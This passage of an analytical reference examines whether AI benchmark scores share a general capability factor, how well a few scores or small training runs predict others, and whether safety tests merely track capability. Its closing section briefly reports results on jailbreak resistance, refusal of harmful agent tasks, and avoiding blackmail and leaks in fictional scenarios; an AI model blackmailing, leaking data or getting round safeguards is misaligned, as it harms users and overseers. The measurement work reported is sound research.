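With four models, a share of 64% is very weak evidence about whether the benchmarks agree. Even four unrelated benchmarks would give a first-component share of roughly 60% on average, because the scores of four models can vary in only three independent directions. A low correlation in this period also doesn't rule out a strong underlying one. If two benchmarks had a true correlation of 0.9, the correlation in a sample of four models could fall anywhere from about −0.45 to almost 1. Three of the four benchmarks (all except MATH) were also near their ceiling by then, which weakens correlations.

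The earlier drop, from the second period to the third, is based on more data. It also appears when Krakauer adds a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond. The first component's share then falls from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. The shuffling test shows that both periods have a general factor, but it does not test whether that factor became weaker.

Release dates might explain this drop, although Krakauer argues that they can't because models within a period are only a few months apart. The second period lasted 13 months and the third only six. Scores on MATH rose by about 34 points a year, so the trend alone could spread models over about 37 points in the second period and 17 in the third. If the third period's models covered half as wide a range of ability, the formula for range restriction given earlier would lower a correlation of 0.90 to 0.72, close to the table's average of 0.73.

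Even a real decline would not show that larger models have less closely related abilities, because between the two periods developers also adopted new designs, tuned more models for programming and began to connect models to outside tools.

A second analysis adds the 22 models one at a time, in order of release, and recalculates the components at each step. The first component's share never falls below 90%. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. Krakauer points out that pooling old and new models hides any late decline. A statistical test detects a break in early 2024, but each step adds only one model to the last, so the test treats nearly identical samples as separate observations.

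Krakauer reports that effective dimensionality on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. The 1.9 must be a mistake. The final step includes all 19 models with complete scores, and their first component accounts for 90% of the variance, so the effective dimensionality can't exceed 1/0.9², or 1.23. Krakauer gives 1.23 elsewhere in the paper.

The general factor stays almost the same when DeepSeek V3 joins the five-benchmark sample. The first component's weights rotate by 6.4 degrees, far more than at most other steps, and Krakauer considers this change the most important result. But the weights before and after the rotation have a cosine similarity of 0.994.

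### What remains without the general factor?

To look for specialisation beyond the general factor, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. One might expect correlations close to zero if a general factor explained all the agreement. Krakauer concludes that, once the general factor is removed, models gain in one ability at the expense of another.

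The subtraction itself produces an average like this. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so after its removal each model's remainders add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have negative ones elsewhere. For K benchmarks with equal weights and equally variable remainders, the average correlation is exactly

−1/(K − 1)

This is −0.25 for five benchmarks, almost the same as the result, and −1 for two. The two test scores of the five example models at the start of this reference have a correlation of 0.95, but subtracting the first component leaves remainders that are exact opposites.

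Individual pairs can still be informative when their correlations are far from −0.25. The correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both need long reasoning, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, which Krakauer describes as tests of routine execution. Between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, it was −0.80. This suggests a real difference between the two kinds of task, though it accounts for little of the variation in scores, since the first component explained 90%. The grouping was also only partly stable. From the second period to the third, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed near −0.75.

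### Removing the trend over time

Krakauer's other correction works like Kearns's correction for model size, but uses a straight-line trend over release dates. A positive residual means that the model scored above the trend for its release date. This correction does not force correlations to be negative.

Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After correction for release date, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Even GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the pair with the most negative remainders in the previous test, had a correlation of 0.47. Models that scored higher than their release date predicted on one of these two benchmarks therefore tended to do so on the other, whereas a trade-off would have produced a negative correlation.

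Krakauer treats 77% as the current strength of the general factor because it matches the figure for the third period. But the corrected analysis includes all 19 models, so it describes the whole span of dates. It shows that steady progress inflates the agreement between benchmarks, but not that the agreement is shrinking.

### A larger sample from July 2026

If reasoning models had broken up the general factor, newer and larger samples should show it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The main sample has 96 entries, each with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. These entries cover 89 distinct models, because some models appear more than once with different settings for how long they reason.

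The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. If the average correlation had been 0.43, as in Krakauer's last period, the first component would have accounted for about 48%. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data of the same shape would exceed 5% of the time.

Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. In Zhu's analysis, this factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that three factors explained together, and 59.6% after a correction for release date. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 points. Comparisons with random data supported only one factor both before and after the correction.

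Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another and did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. The scores still varied slightly along more than one dimension. A single average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in scores on the work benchmarks, and three factors predicted 81%. The improvement was about as large for the academic tests, but with a different type of prediction model, the single average predicted better than the three factors.

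These 96 entries differ widely in ability. Benchmarks could agree much less among the few best models, because a narrower range of ability lowers correlations (range restriction). In a group with a quarter of the full sample's spread in ability, a correlation of 0.79 would fall to about 0.31.

### A component that separates Claude from other models

Epoch AI used a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023, and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, compared with Zhu's 79%, but the two figures do not show a change over time. Epoch AI's set includes tests of understanding video, operating a computer and building a factory in a game, which would probably agree less closely than mostly text-based tests. Epoch AI also estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models.

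The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to tasks that a model carries out over many steps, such as simulated office work, and negative weight to visual tests and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI. These ten models are weak evidence of a general pattern, since they come from only two developers and each developer's models probably share much of their training.

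Later results suggest that part of the pattern is real. To compare a model's strengths, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* starts from the formula behind the index:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To get a mathematics score, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's D and α fixed and estimates C again from the mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than expected from its general score.

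In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* applied this method to Anthropic's models. In most generations, Claude models' software engineering scores were higher than their general scores, and their mathematics scores were lower. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

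The general index can hide specialisation because it gives each model one value of C. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field. DeepSeek Coder, a 33-billion-parameter model from November 2023, may be an example. It scored 96, while Yi, a general-purpose model from the same month with 34 billion parameters, scored 117.

### Which model leads depends on the index

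The newest models are still stronger in some areas than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Lee's general and software scores and on two indices from the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Lee's scores and the Artificial Analysis indices use different scales.

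| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, general | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis, general | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis, programming | 67 | 70 |

Both organisations rank Claude higher at programming but disagree about which model is better overall. The ECI gaps are small. The 90% intervals for the general scores of leading models from mid-2026 were about six points wide, and single-domain scores are based on fewer benchmarks.

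More precise estimates might not settle the disagreement. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a new Bayesian method for calculating the index and the probability that one model is more capable than another. The method gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. That probability depends on the benchmarks in the index and on the assumption that one number can describe a model, so the two models could still rank in a different order on another set of benchmarks, like the one in the table.

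Bogaart and colleagues also report a general score of 169 for Astra, three points above Lee's figure. The change of method moved scores by only about one point on average, though Epoch AI notes that scores can also shift when new benchmark results arrive. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, which set a record of 174.

The gaps within these profiles are small compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the highest general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Astra scores six points higher in mathematics than in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

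The true gap could be larger, because Astra has almost reached the top of some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, compared with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. These percentages do not show how uneven the model is, since the tests differ in difficulty. Scores near the ceiling are also hard to convert into capability, because a model much better at mathematics than Astra would score only slightly higher on FrontierMath Tier 4. In the ECI formula, raising a score from 98% to 99% takes about 18 times as large an increase in C as raising it from 50% to 51%.

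### One ability or many?

A strong general factor is consistent with both a single underlying ability and many separate abilities, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. AlphaGo, a program from 2016, resembles the contingent world because it could beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models are closer to the deep world, since they learned to predict ordinary text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks.

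Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Later Claude models have a smaller mathematics gap, but this does not settle the question, because Anthropic may have trained them on more mathematics or progress in programming may have carried over.

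Developers' spending on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries, is also some evidence for the contingent world. But reinforcement learning in these environments could improve abilities well outside the target industry, so the spending alone doesn't show that abilities are separate.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics, and measure them in others, such as law or planning. All the scores should rise in the deep world, but mainly the mathematics score in the contingent world. The copies would need similar practice with answer formats and long reasoning, or gains from better test technique could be mistaken for general ability. Published scores for leading models can't replace this experiment, because developers train those models in many fields at once.

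EBR-bench, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in July, is one candidate for the test on unusual tasks that Epoch AI proposes. It uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience, and they struggle with it. To tell the two worlds apart, we need to know whether the models that do best elsewhere also do best at the game, because low scores alone are consistent with both. Epoch AI also warns of a bias here, since benchmarks attract more attention when leading models fail them.

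The recent acceleration in AI progress might provide a third kind of evidence. The record score on the general ECI rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among non-reasoning models. But Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up may be limited to tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. If performance on tasks that are harder to check has improved more slowly, abilities would be drifting apart even while the general score rose faster.

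The separate scores for mathematics and software engineering can't reveal such a drift, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They show which models are relatively strong in a field, but not whether models are improving faster in that field than in others. To detect the drift, researchers would have to track results on the same hard-to-check tasks from before September 2024 to the present and compare the rate of improvement with that in mathematics and programming.

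## Can small models or a few benchmarks predict the rest?

A few benchmarks partly predict a model's other scores, though less well than they would if a single dimension explained nearly all the differences between models. Five scores are typically enough to predict a model's others to within about five points, and small training runs usually identify the better of two datasets for a larger model. Forecasts for single tasks are much less reliable, and some safety tests have little relation to general capability.

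### How much can a few scores reveal?

Even strong correlations leave plenty of room for error. Suppose that all benchmarks depend equally on one general factor, so that every pair correlates at r. The best prediction from K benchmarks then explains this share of the variance in scores on another one:

Kr² / (1 + (K − 1)r)

The table uses r = 0.73, Epoch AI's median for current benchmarks. The last column compares the standard deviation of the prediction errors with that of the scores.

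| Benchmarks used | Variance explained | Error relative to spread of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 68% |
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| Unlimited | 73% | 52% |

Five benchmarks predict the score on another benchmark almost as well as an unlimited number would. General ability cannot explain the remaining 27% of the variance, because it is either noise or specific to the benchmark being predicted. To predict more accurately, researchers need benchmarks that share more than general ability with the target.

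### Observational scaling laws

To fit an ordinary scaling law, a developer trains one design at several sizes, but most model families have only three to five. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto suggested a cheaper method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used 77 published models from 21 families, with scores on eight standard benchmarks. The method has three steps:

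1. Use principal component analysis to reduce each model's benchmark scores to a few capability scores, S. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.
2. Within each family, relate each capability score to training compute, C, with a straight line: S = θ log C + ν. The values of θ and ν differ between families, because some gain more capability from the same compute.
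3. Relate the capability scores to performance on a new task with a logistic curve: performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·S + α))). Here β·S is a weighted sum of the capability scores, and β and α are the same for every family.

A tenfold increase in compute raised the first capability score by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in Pythia. The straight lines explained over 90% of the variance within families, but a line fitted to as few as three models often does that.

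The key assumption for convergence, made in the third step, is that two models with the same capability scores will do equally well on the new task, even if one learned mostly from code and the other from ordinary text. This step doesn't require knowing a model's training compute, so it also works for models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting stronger ones. Using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, they accurately predicted several abilities that others had called emergent. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. The general component alone was not enough for the agent tasks, because programming ability was especially important.

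### Other tasks predict better than model size

Kearns compared this method with two others on the 19 BBH tasks, leaving out one task at a time. Two of the three first estimated each model's abilities from the other 18 tasks. One used principal components, as Ruan and colleagues did, and the other used Kearns's own factor model, which includes model size. The third used size alone. Kearns fitted all three to the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task and then used them to predict the highest 20%.

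The table gives squared errors on the transformed scale described earlier, so they are not percentages. The last column leaves out a task about sequences of events, on which all three methods did worst.

| Method | Mean error | Median error | Mean without the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Observational method | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 1.76 | 2.35 |

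Predictions from size alone had the largest error on all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks therefore provide a lot of information beyond parameter count, which fits the finding that task scores still correlate after correcting for size. This was a fairly easy test, though, because all the tasks are multiple-choice questions from one benchmark and many of the models share a base model.

Kearns's factor model did better than the observational method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of the difference in means. A more sensitive test, comparing the errors task by task, gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns also gave the factor model transformed scores and the observational method raw ones, so even a real advantage might not come from including size.

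### Predicting the scores of current models

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* studied a harder version of the problem, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks but only 23% of the possible scores public. The researchers hid half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the model's general level, the benchmark's difficulty and two further dimensions. The median error was 4.6 points.

Surprisingly, the errors did not change significantly when the researchers removed all the other benchmarks in the target benchmark's category, such as mathematics. Predictions did get worse when they removed the benchmarks that correlated most closely with the target, whatever their subject. This supports the view that most agreement between benchmarks is not specific to a subject.

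The researchers also looked for the five most informative benchmarks. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles) and Codeforces (competitive programming), which predicted scores with a median error of 3.9 points. This figure is too low because they chose and tested the five benchmarks on the same data, and because they counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. The average model had 31 public scores, so up to a sixth of its predictions were automatically correct.

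A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 models, using only data from models released before each one. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Known scores again counted as perfect predictions, so part of the improvement is automatic. Some of these models had little more than 20 scores, so ten known scores could be almost half the total.

Errors of this size matter when models have similar scores. The predictions ranked 84% of model pairs correctly, rising to 92% when the true gap was at least five points. Many gaps between leading models are smaller than that.

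Stronger models were easier to predict, as they should be if capability profiles become more regular as models improve. But this could also be because most of the 84 models were recent, so a weak or old model had fewer similar models to compare it with. Among the 25 models with published sizes, the analysis found no significant relation between prediction error and parameter count.

### From one model size to the next

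Forecasting a larger model's scores from those of smaller models is a different problem, because it requires extrapolating beyond the data. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, tested whether tasks that improve a lot with one increase in model size also improve a lot with the next. For Google's PaLM models, a task's gain between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in its gain between 62 and 540 billion. Results were similar for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models.

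Past gains can be a poor guide to later ones, even when scores depend only on model size. In the earlier example with two S-shaped curves, the early task gains 48 points between 1 and 10 billion parameters but only 2 points between 10 and 100 billion. The late task gains 12 points and then 76 over the same ranges.

The shape of the curves is probably not the whole explanation. The post's author also converted the Gopher scores to log-odds, which turns S-shaped curves into straight lines, and still found no correlation. Noise could have hidden one. If the middle-sized model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Suppose each task's true gain is the same at both steps and varies between tasks with variance v, while luck adds variance e to every score. The correlation between the two gains is then

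(v − e) / (v + 2e)

This is −0.5 when only luck differs between tasks and zero when v equals e. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. However, each comparison used only three model sizes, and commenters pointed out that some of the smaller models scored near chance.

Fitting a curve to many models works better. In its 2023 study of benchmark predictability, Epoch AI used 36 model sizes from 11 designs. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark scores, and tested the curve on larger models left out of the fit. For overall scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by about 6 points on average. Errors grew with larger increases in compute, and the method worked badly when all the available models had low scores.

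Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half of the forecasts had errors below 10%, but some were far off, especially for tasks scored as multiple choice. Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks cancel out. If forecasts for 20 tasks had independent errors of 15 points each, the error in their average would be about 3.4 points. A predictable average is therefore weak evidence that the tasks improve together.

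*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) also predicted average performance from loss, but left predicting individual tasks for future work. Lourie and colleagues re-examined its 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 39% of them.

That percentage depends on the set-up. In another group's experiments, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend, but the models covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend was clearer over a wider range. The text used to measure loss matters too. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they used computer code.

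### Can small training runs choose the data?

Developers often need a small experiment only to rank their options, for example to predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small experiments do this, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. It ranked the datasets by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

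Comparing the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset for 1-billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and 80% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6. The amount of training text was proportional to model size, so compute rose with the square of the parameter count, and a 150-million-parameter run used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes gave no better decisions for the same compute.

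The results varied greatly between tasks. Predicting results on ARC-Easy (school science) took very little compute, while predictions for BoolQ were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained copies of the largest models. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer helped on several tasks, as it did in the experiments by Heineman and colleagues. With this change, Magnusson and colleagues made the right choice more than 80% of the time on benchmarks including MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the full compute, about what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters.

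Such experiments usually train every small model with the same settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly increasing the learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Developers of large models tune these settings for the dataset they choose, so a ranking based on fixed settings may not hold for large models.

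Their remedy was to train the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. This raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95 across 23 datasets. They explain why with an approximation for the change in test loss after one training step:

change in loss ≈ −ηA + η²B/2

Here η is the learning rate, A measures how well the training data's gradient matches the test data's, and B measures the curvature of the loss. When η is tiny, the first term dominates, so the ranking depends on how useful the training data are for the test text. At ordinary learning rates, B can change the ranking. The correlation of 0.95 is for loss on one general collection of text, so the ranking may differ on individual tasks.

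Lourie and colleagues found in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments that small models need careful tuning because few settings work well. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. Small models may appear to differ only because some had luckier settings. Even with careful tuning, small errors add up when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models.

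*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same 25 datasets with even smaller models, of 4 to 90 million parameters. Accuracy and loss on general text are not good guides in models this small, so the paper looks for substitutes.

### Do safety tests add anything to capability scores?

A benchmark adds little information if other scores can predict its results. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far safety tests overlap with capability in 26 chat models. It used the first principal component of the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks as a general capability score, then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety test.

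MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena test how well answers match human preferences, and developers often treat them as measures of alignment. Their scores correlated strongly with capability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as low. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 is roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so Chatbot Arena's true correlation could be low by that standard.

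A valid safety test may correlate strongly with capability, since more capable models may really be safer in some ways. A very noisy test would correlate weakly with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. One way to check a test is to compare its results with those of other tests of the same safety property.

Scores on a few benchmarks often don't predict the rest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as those for the same concept. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated only weakly, perhaps because their designers understood it differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks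 than with other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so a reported improvement in bias may mainly reflect better reasoning.

The scoring rule can also affect whether scores on a safety test correlate with capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85.

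An apparent trade-off also disappeared with more models. Among seven models, those that were more accurate on R-Judge's safe records tended to refuse harmful tasks less often on another test, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

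Some safety scores contained information that capability scores did not. After a correction for MMLU and GPQA scores, AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the relationship is plausible because both tests measure whether models comply with harmful requests. The combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated positively with success on customer-service tasks (0.60) but negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).
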